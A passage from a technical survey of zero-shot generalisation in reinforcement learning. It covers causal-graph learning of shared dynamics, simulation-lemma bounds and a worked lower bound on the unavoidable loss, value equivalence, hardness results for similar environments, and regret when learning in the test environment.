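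Marx and colleagues cite a proof that such exact cancellations are rare: among discrete systems without cycles, faithfulness fails only for a vanishingly small share of the possible probability values. They also cite evidence that apparent violations turn up "surprisingly often" in finite samples. In this algorithm, the cancellation depends on the switches being up exactly half the time, which uniform sampling guarantees. If each switch were up in 60% of the draws, the light would be on in 40% of the draws with the first switch up and in 60% of those with it down, and the tests would find both arrows.

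Conditional tests are a more general remedy. Marx and colleagues prove that in a triple like this one, each pair becomes dependent once the third variable is known. The algorithm could therefore test each pair for fixed values of the other features and keep an arrow if any test shows dependence. The standard method that Wadhwa and Dong analyse also uses conditional tests, but it deletes an arrow if any test shows independence, so without faithfulness it would miss the switches too.

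Conditional tests need more data because the samples have to cover the possible values of the other features. In the result Wadhwa and Dong use, the number of samples grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of combinations of these values. The robot has three other features with 1,000 combinations, so sensitive tests need about 32 times as many samples. With nineteen other features, the factor is more than three billion. When each feature has only a few parents, the tests only need to hold small groups of features fixed, and the number of samples stays manageable. Wadhwa and Dong treat such a limit on the number of parents as domain expertise and calculate how many samples it saves.

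### The simulated people

Mutti and colleagues' simulation of weight and academic performance could not have revealed this problem, because its effects add up. Each parent shifts the outcome in one direction, so a pairwise test can detect it. In the shared model, a person's next academic performance is the current level plus 0.2 times diet, 0.5 times sleep and 0.8 times study, minus 0.8. The next weight is the current weight minus 0.5 times diet and 0.5 times exercise, plus 1. Both include random noise, and every variable takes one of three values, representing below average, average and above average.

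The researchers repeated the experiment ten times, with three people in the training set. The error in the graph, measured as the number of changes needed to turn the estimated graph into the true one, fell to zero as the number of samples increased. The model's error stayed at about 0.05 because the training set was uneven. For a person outside the training set, the agent came close to the optimal value, with an error that Mutti and colleagues describe as small.

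The experiment is weak evidence for such a general theorem. There are only nine states, and the new person comes from the same random process as the training set. Mutti and colleagues did not vary the number of features, their possible values or the horizon, so the experiment does not test how the number of samples needed grows with them. They do not report λ, which is needed to compare the loss on the new person with the guarantee. They also do not compare the algorithm with a simpler one, such as planning with the average of the three people and no graph. The experiment does show that the steps work together when the effects are additive and the environments are similar.

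### Without the oracle, the given features or discrete values

The algorithm needs a list of meaningful features, a finite number of values for each feature, and an oracle that can put an environment into any state. Researchers have relaxed all three requirements, mostly for agents that learn in a single environment.

Three of the same authors removed the need for the oracle in a later paper, *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023). Its algorithm, C-PSRL, learns by playing ordinary episodes. It starts with part of the causal graph, such as the links between a patient's vital signs that doctors already know. Before each episode it draws a complete graph consistent with that part, draws probability tables for the graph, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. After the episode it updates the probabilities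 it assigns to different graphs and tables. Because it evaluates whole sets of parents together, it could discover the rule for the two switches.

The regret bound of C-PSRL grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Part of the bound comes from not knowing the full graph, and this part shrinks by about 30% for each additional parent per feature that the agent knows in advance. In a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, C-PSRL found a good policy efficiently, while a version without any graph was still losing reward at a steady rate after 400 episodes. The analysis of the learned graph makes two assumptions. The first is weaker than faithfulness, and the two switches satisfy it. The second is that leaving out any true arrow lowers the achievable value by more than ε. Under these assumptions, the learned graph contains all the true arrows but may also contain some false ones.

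C-PSRL still needs the features in advance. Its guarantee is an average over environments drawn from its prior, and it learns afresh in each one. Mutti and colleagues suggest first learning the arrows common to many environments, then giving them to C-PSRL as prior knowledge in a new one. They also point out that exact planning in MDPs described by features is intractable in general. The earlier algorithm's planner has the same difficulty, and its sample bounds don't account for it.

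*From Pixels to Factors* (2025) learns features from images instead of requiring them in advance, choosing variables that the agent can control independently. It describes older algorithms, from 2006 onwards, that discover the graph while acting, including one for continuous states and actions, and notes that all of them need the features in advance. Continuous values also make the statistics harder. Wadhwa and Dong analyse only discrete variables because of known hardness results for testing conditional independence between continuous ones, so a continuous version of the algorithm that used such tests would need further assumptions about how smoothly the probabilities vary.

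## What an insufficient shared model costs

Even if the algorithm had unlimited data and learned the shared model exactly, an agent that plans with it could still act badly, because the new environment may differ from the shared model by up to λ at every state and action. Mutti and colleagues call the resulting loss "unavoidable" and say that only interaction with the new environment can remove it. They bound it by 2λSAH³ for tabular MDPs and by 2λH³d_S·n^(2Z+1) for MDPs described by features, but they do not prove that any agent must lose this much. For the robot with ten-valued features and a horizon of 10, the second bound is 600 million times λ, although the total reward in an episode is at most 10, and the true loss is far smaller than the bound but not zero.

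### How a small error grows over an episode

The *simulation lemma* bounds how much a policy's value can change when one set of transition probabilities replaces another. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) includes a version for fixed-length episodes, which applies directly here.

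Suppose H = 10 and λ = 0.01. An L1 distance of 0.01 means that the shared model misplaces 0.005 of the probability, giving some next states 0.005 too much in total and others 0.005 too little. In the worst case, this probability moves from a state where the robot would receive a reward of 1 at every remaining step to a state where it would receive nothing. Nine steps remain after the first action, so an error in that transition changes the policy's value by at most 0.005 × 9 = 0.045. An error after the second action changes it by at most 0.04, and the bound keeps falling until it reaches zero after the last action, when no steps remain.

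These amounts can simply be added. Start with the environment's own probabilities and switch to the shared model's one step at a time, beginning at the end of the episode. Each switch alters a single transition, so it changes the value by no more than the amount for that step. After all the switches, the value has changed by at most 0.005 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 0.225. In general, for any policy π,

|V^π in the environment − V^π in the shared model| ≤ (λ/2) × [(H−1) + (H−2) + … + 1] = λH(H−1)/4

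A planner can suffer from this error twice. It may undervalue the best policy by 0.225 and overvalue the policy it picks by another 0.225. Since the chosen policy π̂ looks at least as good in the shared model as the best one, the real loss cannot exceed the sum of the two errors, 0.45:

V*(M, r) − V^π̂(M, r) ≤ λH(H−1)/2

The rubber and ice floors can be used to check the bound. The average model is at distance 0.9 from each floor's model, so with a horizon of 2 the bound is 0.9. In the average model a hard push is worth 0.5 and a gentle push 0.45, so the planner pushes hard. On ice it loses 0.8, which is within the bound.

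For larger gaps the bound becomes too pessimistic. With λ = 0.2 and H = 10 it allows a loss of 9, because it lets the model misplace another 0.1 of the probability at every step, as if none of it had gone astray before. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states. At least 90% of the overlap survives each step, so after nine steps the distributions still share 39% of their probability, where the simple sum would leave only 10%. Their bound on the error in a policy's value is

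H − (2/λ) × [1 − (1 − λ/2)^H]

which is 3.49 in this case, so the planner loses at most 6.97. When λH is small, the two bounds nearly coincide. At λ = 0.01 the refinement lowers the limit on the planner's loss only from 0.45 to 0.444.

### Where the published proof loses ground

Mutti and colleagues also start by writing the change in value as a sum of one-step errors along the policy's path. Multiplying the misplaced probability at each step by the reward still to come would give a total of order H². Instead, they expand the future reward step by step and add the model's errors at all later steps, which the original sum already includes, and this raises the total to order H³.

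The factor SA corrects for uneven visits. The algorithm samples all states and actions equally often, but a policy may spend most of its time at one state-action pair, so the proof multiplies the error by the number of pairs. Jin and colleagues, whose proof served as the template, needed such a correction because their model is accurate only on average over the recorded data. Here λ limits the gap at every state and action, so it does not matter which ones the policy visits.

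In the version with features, the same correction covers every combination of values that 2Z parents can take, which gives n^(2Z). The remaining factors, d_S and n, come from summing errors over features and their values, even though λ already measures the gap for the whole next state. Only this part of the proof requires each feature in the test environment to have at most 2Z parents. The simulation lemma gives a better bound without that condition.

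The extra factors also increase the number of training samples required. If the learned model differs from the true shared model by ε′, the simulation lemma applies with λ + ε′ in place of λ. Keeping the additional loss below ε then requires ε′ = 2ε/(H(H−1)), whereas Mutti and colleagues require ε′ = ε/(2H³·n^(Z+1)). The number of samples grows with 1/ε′², so using the larger ε′ lowers the bound by a factor of about two billion for the robot with a horizon of 10. In the tabular case, the bound's factor of S⁴A²H⁶ becomes S²H⁴. Mutti and colleagues leave open whether their factors of S, A and H are necessary. This calculation removes a factor of S²A²H², provided the rest of the proof holds.

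### Two environments that no single policy can serve

None of this shows that an agent must lose reward. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with an example in which the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while the model wrongly predicts a λ/2 chance per step of falling into a state that gives none. The model's prediction is as wrong as the bound allows, but the agent has no choices to make, so it loses no reward by planning with the wrong model. A lower bound on the reward lost in planning needs an example where the agent has a choice.

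Suppose a robot starts on a slippery platform and can nudge itself forwards or backwards. Whichever it does, it slides off with probability 1/H at each step, and otherwise stays where it is. It lands either on a charger, where it earns 1 per step until the episode ends, or in a pit, where it earns nothing. The platform itself pays nothing. With H = 10 and λ = 0.01, the chances at each step are:

| | Charger | Pit | Stay on the platform |
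|---|---|---|---|
| Forward nudge in environment 1, backward nudge in environment 2 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| Backward nudge in environment 1, forward nudge in environment 2 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.9 |
| Either nudge in the shared model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The shared model is the average of the two environments, and its distance from each is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, as required.

The robot is still on the platform at step t with probability 0.9^(t−1). If it then slides onto the charger, it earns 1 at each of the remaining 10 − t steps. Adding up the products gives

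9 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.9² × 7 + … + 0.9⁸ × 1 = 34.87

A robot that always makes the better nudge therefore earns 0.055 × 34.87 = 1.92, and one that always makes the worse nudge earns 0.045 × 34.87 = 1.57, a difference of 0.35.

Whatever the robot does at a given step, it is wrong in one of the two environments. If it nudges forwards with probability 0.7, for instance, it loses 30% of that step's share of the 0.35 in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. For every policy, the losses in the two environments add up to 0.35, so the larger is at least 0.17. A robot that tosses a coin at each step loses 0.17 in both. The nudges are equivalent in the shared model, and if a planner that uses it chooses the same one every time, it loses 0.35 in one of the environments. The simulation lemma's upper bound on the loss is 0.45, and the bound of Mutti and colleagues, with three states and two actions, is 2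 × 0.01 × 3 × 2 × 1,000 = 120.

As with rubber and ice, more training would not help the robot identify which environment it is in. All four assumptions hold because the multipliers for landing on the charger (1.1 and 0.9) average 1, and so do those for the pit.

Memory within the episode does not help either. The chance of staying on the platform is 0.9 for both nudges in both environments, so a robot that starts by assigning equal probability to the two environments still does so after any number of steps there. It first gets evidence of which environment it is in when it lands on the charger or in the pit, and by then it has no decisions left to make. That evidence could help only in a later episode in the same environment.

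The same calculation for any horizon gives a loss of at least

λH²(1 − 1/H)^H / 2

in one of the two environments. For long horizons this is about 0.18λH². With λ fixed at 0.01, the figures are:

| Horizon | Loss that no policy can avoid | Bound from the simulation lemma | Published tabular bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 120 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 960 |
| 100 | 18.3 | 49.5 | 120,000 |

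Mutti and colleagues are therefore right that some loss is unavoidable, but its order is λH². Their H³ and their factors for the number of states, actions and features come from their method of proof. With a gap of only 0.01, the agent can lose 18 of the maximum 100 units of reward in a 100-step episode.

The formula applies only up to λ = 1/H, where the less favourable nudge never reaches the charger and the unavoidable loss is already close to a fifth of the largest possible return. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that the learning itself can also be intractable, even when the environments are similar. They conclude that the distance used in the simulation lemma is the wrong measure of similarity for generalisation.

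The square of the horizon also appears when episodes have no fixed end. There, theorists usually multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1, and treat 1/(1−γ) as the effective horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the longest effective horizon at which one policy cannot beat another by more than a chosen margin in the model while losing to it by more than that margin in the environment. For a margin of 1 and λ = 0.01, that horizon is about 15 steps. Cutting λ to a quarter of that value extends the horizon only to about 29 steps.

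Smaller reversals are much harder to rule out. The same paper proves that a model must reverse the order of some pair of policies unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment rates every policy the same. This holds even among nearly optimal policies, so an agent cannot avoid every reversal by considering only good ones.

### Errors that do not matter for a given reward

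The loss on the platform depends on what the robot earns. If the pit also paid 1 per step, both nudges would be equally good in both environments, and the shared model would lead to an optimal policy. Yet λ would still be 0.01, because it depends only on the transition probabilities. An error at state s and action a affects the predicted value only through the sum over next states

Σ [P_G(s′ | s, a) − P_i(s′ | s, a)] × V(s′)

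where V(s′) is the reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards. Moving probability between two states of equal value leaves this sum unchanged. The simulation lemma has to allow for the worst case, in which the model moves probability from the most valuable states to the least valuable.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that further improvement has to come from the objective used to train the model, because tightening the analysis of the lemma further would help little. One such objective is to model accurately only those aspects of the environment that affect the agent's plans. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise. A planner typically works by repeated *Bellman updates*, each of which replaces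 a guess v of each state's value with the expected immediate reward plus the expected v of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v, if these updates give the same results in both.

The four-cell robot has eight combinations of cell and push, each with four probabilities that sum to 1, so its dynamics contain 24 free numbers. If the rewards are known and the policies cover both pushes in every cell, one function v imposes one equation for each combination, which leaves up to 16 numbers free. A second function leaves up to eight, and a third determines the dynamics completely, as long as each function adds new information. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains.

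They also prove that, when a model is too simple to represent the environment exactly, the usual method of fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can miss an available value-equivalent model. Such a model may do better to ignore some transitions.

In practice, a planner needs only the correct values of policies, so its model doesn't have to be accurate for arbitrary functions v. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model assign the right value to every policy under one given reward function. Many wrong models usually meet this requirement, and an optimal policy in any of them is optimal in the real environment. Such a model can be wrong about features that don't affect values, such as the background of an image. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, the training of MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess, shogi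 and Atari games by planning with a learned model, reduces an upper bound on the error in these values.

The carpet and tile floors are 0.2 from their shared model because they change the robot's speed differently. If the robot earns reward only for a high battery charge, the best policy can ignore speed, because the next charge on these floors depends only on the current charge and the push. The shared model predicts that charge correctly, so planning with it loses no reward, even though the simulation lemma allows a loss of up to 9 over ten steps.

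*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares two ways for an agent to choose between candidate actions. The agent can simulate H steps and score the outcome, in which case the error may grow in proportion to H. It does not grow with H² because the only reward, between 0 and 1, comes at the end. Or the agent can predict the final reward directly, with a single error that does not build up over simulated steps. In both cases, the agent loses at most twice its prediction error.

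These savings last only while the reward stays the same. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) describe a maze with one goal, where the value of a place depends only on its distance from the goal. A model that confuses two equally distant places gives correct values for this goal but can fail for another. They prove that, in general, the values for a single reward function do not determine the transition probabilities, even if those values are known for every policy and discount factor. For almost any choice of as many reward functions as there are states, the values do determine the probabilities.

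Definition 1 allows every reward function with values between 0 and 1. Suppose the shared model is at a distance λ from the environment at some state and action. If the reward is 1 in exactly those next states whose probability the model underestimates, and 0 in all others, then the model underestimates the expected reward at the next step by λ/2. The model can therefore give correct values for all allowed rewards only if λ is zero.

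Incorrect values do not always lead to bad decisions. If a robot's actions have no effect on where it goes, its best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward, so even a completely wrong model of its movements would do no harm. The pole on the cart is a milder case, since a different pole does not change the best policy. A small λ guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when λ is large.

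A designer who knew the possible rewards in advance could measure the gap between environments by how much it changes values under those rewards, and that effect may be far smaller than λ. In systematic generalisation, the agent learns its reward function only after training, so it cannot tell during training which errors will be harmless.

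## Proofs that similar environments can still defeat generalisation

On the slippery platform, no single policy works in both environments. Malik and colleagues proved that even when the environments in a family differ only slightly and share an optimal policy, finding that policy can take an impossible amount of experience.

The agent's goal is to find one policy with a high average value over a random choice of environment. The total reward in an episode is at most 1, however long the episode lasts. Because the number of states may be infinite, a vector of d numbers describes each state and action. Learning counts as tractable if the number of queries to a sampling oracle is polynomial in d, the number of actions |A| and the horizon H. Each query also returns a reward, since the agent isn't told the rewards in advance.

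### Weak and strong proximity

Malik and colleagues first assume that, at every state and action, rewards differ between environments by at most ξ_r and next-state probabilities by at most ξ_tr in total variation distance. By the simulation lemma, a policy's value then changes by at most (ξ_r + ξ_tr)H from one environment to another. If ξ_r and ξ_tr are both well below 1/H, transfer is trivial because the agent can solve one environment and use the same policy in all of them. For example, with H = 100, identical rewards and ξ_tr = 0.0001, that policy's value is within 0.02 of optimal in every environment.

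*Weak proximity* adds that some policy is within α of the best in every environment, starting from the usual initial state. *Strong proximity* requires the same policy to be within α of the best from every state, including states it would never reach.

Weak proximity is not enough for efficient generalisation once the differences are of order 1/H. Malik and colleagues prove that some families require on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries to find a policy within 1/4 of the best average. This holds even though the environments share the same deterministic transitions, the shared policy is exactly optimal (α = 0), and the agent can solve any single environment with about |A|H^k queries, where k is a constant of at least 3.

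### A route hidden in a tree

The proof uses a branching tree. For example, a robot might move down through a building with 100 levels, turning left or right at each one. Halfway down, its turns have led it into one of 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) wings. Each wing contains one route that has a total reward of 1.

Within each environment, the rewarded route follows the same sequence of turns in every wing but one, and this sequence changes from environment to environment. In the remaining wing, the rewarded route never changes, so a robot that takes it receives a reward of 1 in every environment. Any route in the other wings yields almost no reward on average, because it matches the rewarded sequence in only a small fraction of environments.

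A single environment is easy to solve. The robot picks any wing and looks for the first reward on its route, which can be in about two million places when k = 3. It then follows a trail of rewards of about 1/29 each. But the wing is almost certainly ordinary, so the route will be useless in other environments.

The robot has to inspect the wings one by one to find the special one. It can use the sampling oracle to start anywhere, but this doesn't reveal which wing is special. The vectors that describe the states don't help either, because Malik and colleagues generate them at random, without reference to the rewards.

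The published bound of |A|^H is too high for this tree. Once the robot knows the sequence of turns in one ordinary wing, it can check any other wing with a single query by looking for a reward in the corresponding place. About |A|^(H/2) queries are therefore enough, and the proof supports only that exponent. The number of queries is still exponential in the horizon, so the conclusion holds.

A second construction keeps the reward the same and varies the transitions. The tree now ends in long corridors, and the robot earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the far end of one. In most corridors it has a 10/H chance of dropping out at each of H/2 steps, so it reaches the end less than 1% of the time. The other corridors are safe, but only one is safe in every environment.

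Training an agent to learn faster in a new environment is no easier in these families. Malik and colleagues prove that an agent must make exponentially many queries during training before it can learn a new environment with substantially fewer than the |A|H^k queries it would need without training. Finding a representation of the states that would make generalisation easy can also take exponentially many queries.

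These are worst cases, designed to contain no clues. A real building might have signs on the doors, and the theorem does not rule out an agent that learns to read them.

### When the same policy is best from every state

Strong proximity excludes the tree, because the best turns from the entrance of an ordinary wing depend on the environment. When strong proximity holds, Malik and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for families with identical, deterministic transitions. At the first step, the agent samples n environments and tries every action in each. An oracle estimates the most reward the agent could still collect from each resulting state. The agent averages these estimates over the environments, keeps the best action, and repeats this from the next state. The averages are comparable because, with identical, deterministic transitions, the same actions lead to the same state in every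 environment.

To come within ε of the best average with probability 1 − δ, apart from errors due to α and the oracle, the agent needs

n = (H²/ε²) × ln(2H|A|/δ)

environments per step. For a horizon of 10, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 67,000.

In the tree, this algorithm would fail at the first turn. Every wing has a perfect route, so the oracle would return 1 for both left and right in every environment. The averages would not show that the perfect routes differ. Strong proximity prevents this, because a single policy then achieves nearly all of the oracle's values.

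The positive result holds only when outcomes are deterministic and the environments share the same dynamics, so it does not cover the rubber and ice floors. Malik and colleagues call the setting a toy one. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites their work as showing that, in the worst case, efficient generalisation requires environments to share an optimal policy. But the tree's environments share one from the initial state, and this does not make generalisation efficient. Malik and colleagues suggest that the exact condition lies between weak and strong proximity.

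### Opposed actions and the best average policy

In the tree a good policy exists but is too expensive to find. Ye and colleagues describe a simpler family in which no good policy exists. A robot faces ten buttons and presses one. In environment i, only button i pays 1. If environment i has probability p_i and the robot presses button i with probability q_i, its expected reward is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₀q₁₀ ≤ the largest p_i

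A robot that doesn't know which of ten equally likely environments it is in earns at most 0.1, whereas one that knew would earn 1. Adding buttons brings the loss as close to 1 as desired, and no amount of training can reduce this loss. However, these environments are very different from one another, unlike the two on the slippery platform.

Ye and colleagues therefore aim for optimality in expectation when the agent cannot practise in the test environment. Their algorithm, OMERM (optimistic model-based empirical risk minimisation), draws N training environments and keeps a separate model of each. In every round it does the following:

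1. It estimates each environment's transitions and rewards from past observations, and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried.
2. It picks the single policy with the highest average value across these optimistic models.
3. It runs that policy for one episode in every environment and records the results.

If the bonuses cause a policy's value to be overestimated, running that policy produces data that correct the estimate. After the last round, OMERM returns one of the policies it has used, chosen at random.

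N grows with the logarithm of the policy class's *covering number*, divided by ε². The covering number is the smallest number of policies needed so that every policy in the class is close to one of them. When any policy is allowed, the logarithm of the covering number is at most about HSA. For the four-cell robot with a horizon of 10, HSA is 80, so with ε = 0.1, N is about 8,000 environments, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with about 320,000 episodes in each. These numbers do not depend on the size of the family.

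These figures leave out the computing time for the second step. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) studies the problem of deciding whether any single policy reaches a given average reward across a set of fully known MDPs. This problem is NP-complete for horizons of 3 or more, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it. Even guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the best average is NP-hard. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding a policy that does well in the worst environment is NP-hard with only two known transition models. Mutti and colleagues avoid both problems by merging the environments into one shared model before planning. Planning in a single tabular MDP takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the resulting policy can suffer the loss due to λ.

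Merging can go wrong when the data come from fixed records. In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that pooled records without environment labels look exactly like records from one average MDP, weighted by how often each action occurs in each environment. Their example has two environments and three actions, with records from nearly optimal behaviour. The first and third actions appear only where their reward is 1, so in the average MDP both have a reward of 1 and the middle action has a reward of 0. But an agent that chooses between the first and third actions gets an average reward of 0, while the middle action gives 0.5. The algorithm of Mutti and colleagues avoids this problem because it samples every action equally often in every environment.

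Wang and colleagues adapt the idea behind OMERM to such records. Their algorithm, PERM, keeps the environments separate and subtracts a penalty where data are scarce, since the agent cannot collect more. Part of its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of environments. The rest depends on how well the records cover the behaviour of the policy that performs best on average.

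### How the proofs fit with the polynomial guarantee

Mutti and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough, apart from a residual error, while Malik and colleagues prove that some families of environments need exponentially many. These results are compatible because they concern different problems.

| | Mutti and colleagues | Malik and colleagues | Ye and colleagues (OMERM) |
|---|---|---|---|
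| Differences between environments | At most λ from the shared model | Of order 1/H | Any |
| Largest total reward | H | 1 | 1 |
| Reward function | Given to the agent | Learned from samples | Learned from samples |
| Samples counted against | Number of states, or of features | Length d of the feature vector | Number of states |
| Policy required | Near the best in every environment | Near the best average | Near the best average |

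The guarantee of Mutti and colleagues is informative only for much smaller differences. Their residual for tabular MDPs, 2λSAH³, is below the largest possible return only if λ is less than 1/(2SAH²). For the four-cell robot with a horizon of 10, this threshold is 1/1,600. The simulation lemma gives a tighter bound, λH(H−1)/2, but λ is at least 10/H in the family with corridors, so even this bound exceeds the largest possible return and neither result rules out complete failure.

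A bound that is polynomial in the number of states S can still be exponential in the horizon H. A tree with 100 levels has about 2¹⁰⁰ states, so a bound that grows with S⁴ is about 2⁴⁰⁰. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) gives the worst-case number of samples needed to find a good policy in a single MDP with A actions. Even with a sampling oracle, this number is of the order of the smallest of A^H, the number of policies and SA, divided by ε², where ε is the allowed error. When there are few states, SA keeps the number of samples low, but in a tree SA is about as large as A^H.

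With the right features, an agent can learn the tree's transitions from far fewer samples. If each feature records one turn, its next value depends on at most three current features, so the bound of Mutti and colleagues is polynomial in the horizon. Learning the transitions would not help the agent find the special wing, because they are the same in every environment and only the rewards distinguish the wings. An agent given the reward function would not need samples to find the wing, but it would still have to plan in a model with 2¹⁰⁰ states.

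Giving the robot the reward function would also solve the ten-button problem, because the robot could see which button is rewarded. The buttons would remain an obstacle only if they affected the dynamics, for example if each button opened the way to a charger in only one environment. Any shared model would then be at an L1 distance of at least 1 from some environment, so a small λ rules out such a family of environments.

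### Partial observability from limited training

The robot on rubber or ice cannot see which floor it is on. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can have the same difficulty even when it can see everything it needs. In the paper's example, a robotic zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always identifies the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so it always uses the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of the maps in new zoos correctly, it would do better to peek there, even though peeking is the worse strategy in every training zoo.

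Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent starts with a probability for each possible MDP and updates these probabilities on its training data. Each test episode is then like an episode in a latent MDP, with the environment drawn from the MDPs that remain possible. They call this the *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden part is what the agent has not learned. If the initial probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the uncertainty concerns a single true MDP, whereas in meta-reinforcement learning the agent faces many.

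The best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent has up to 20 guesses to name the item of clothing in a picture and loses a point for each wrong one. They used a standard algorithm to train an agent on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, the agent repeated its first answer even after learning that the answer was wrong. An agent that ruled out its wrong guesses did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

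Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.64 to a picture showing a shirt and 0.36 to it showing a coat. If it always answers "shirt", it averages 7.2 wrong guesses. If it answers "shirt" first and switches to "coat" when that is wrong, it averages 0.36. The best policy without memory chooses at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, so it answers "shirt" 57% of the time and averages 0.96 wrong guesses.

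The loss from ignoring evidence can be far larger. *ECHO* (2026) constructs problems with d turns in which a policy that uses the evidence so far always succeeds, while one that knows only the turn number succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d), or about 0.2% for ten turns. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies a similar argument to language models. A model can do perfectly on the standard training objective by memorising the training answers, so the objective does not favour exploring alternatives and correcting mistakes.

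Ghosh and colleagues prove two further results, only the first of which depends on large penalties. A policy can be optimal in 99% of the possible MDPs and still do worse than acting at random if the penalty in the remaining 1% is large enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in systematic generalisation, such a policy loses at most 1% of the largest possible return on average. For the second result, suppose there are two equally likely MDPs and two switches. One switch gives a reward of 1 in the first MDP and 0 in the second, the other does the reverse, and leaving both alone always gives 2/3. An agent without memory does best to leave both alone. This is not the best action in either MDP, so combining their optimal policies would never produce it.

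Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical approximation called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, LEEP did better than PPO in three games and equally well in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not.

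Memory can also reduce the loss from an insufficient shared model. Mutti and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, define a policy that depends only on the current step and state. With the two carts, one of which has crossed steering cables, such a policy turns the intended way half the time, averaged over the carts. A driver who remembers what the lever did on the first turn can infer which cart it is with 90% confidence. The chance of steering the intended way on the second turn is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

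## What interaction with the test environment can recover

Zero-shot guarantees don't account for learning in the test environment. Over K episodes in a new environment that stays the same, even an agent with no prior training can learn to act almost as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Ye and colleagues cite a regret of order √(SAHK) for learning from scratch when the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows. Interaction therefore makes near-optimal performance achievable where it was impossible to guarantee zero-shot, and the remaining question is how much time prior training saves.

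### A head start that wears off

Prior knowledge from training may save very little in the long run. Ye and colleagues construct a family of environments in which it reduces regret by at most a constant factor. They compare an agent that knows exactly how likely each environment is with one that knows only the number of episodes, K. As K grows, the informed agent still has at least 1/16 of the other's regret, and they conjecture that the true fraction could be close to 1. Training provides a fixed amount of knowledge, but the agent needs more as K grows because smaller differences between environments start to matter.

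For a fixed K, training can help a great deal. Ye and colleagues' algorithm for this case, policy collection-elimination, draws a sample of training environments, learns a near-optimal policy for each and tries every policy in every environment. It then looks for a small set of policies, each with a recorded value, such that in nearly every sampled environment at least one policy in the set is near-optimal and earns about its recorded value. In the test environment, the agent plays the policy with the highest recorded value and keeps a running average of the rewards. If the average differs from the recorded value by more than chance can explain, the agent drops that policy and tries the next.

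On the rubber and ice floors, the set contains a hard push and a gentle push, each with a recorded value of 0.9. Suppose K is 10,000 and the robot starts with hard pushes on ice. It earns 0.1 per episode, and the algorithm's threshold makes it switch to gentle pushes after about 53 episodes, for a total loss of about 42. A robot that watched where it landed would switch much sooner, but this algorithm uses only the rewards.

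The algorithm's regret is of order √(CK), up to logarithmic factors, where C is the smallest number of environments whose total probability is at least 1 − 1/√K. The numbers of states and actions no longer appear in the bound. Ye and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is a distribution over environments for which the regret is at least of this order.

The two results are compatible because C depends on both the distribution and K. If each environment is half as likely as the one before, C is 7 for 10,000 episodes and only 10 for a million. If 1,000 environments are equally likely, C is already 990 for 10,000 episodes. SAH is only 80 for the four-cell robot with a horizon of 10, so in that case training would bring no gain over learning from scratch. The factor of 1/16 comes from a continuous family, like floors with every possible friction, where any finite list of environments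 has probability zero. In a finite family, C never exceeds the number of environments, M, so the advantage can last however large K becomes.

### Identify, then commit

If the environments in a finite family are clearly distinct, regret can grow far more slowly than √K. The condition, called *separation*, is that any two environments have at least one state and action where their next-state probabilities differ by at least σ in L1 distance. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used this condition to study robots that train in a simulator with randomly varied friction and other settings before they enter the real world. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) adapted the analysis to K test episodes, assuming that training has revealed all M environments exactly.

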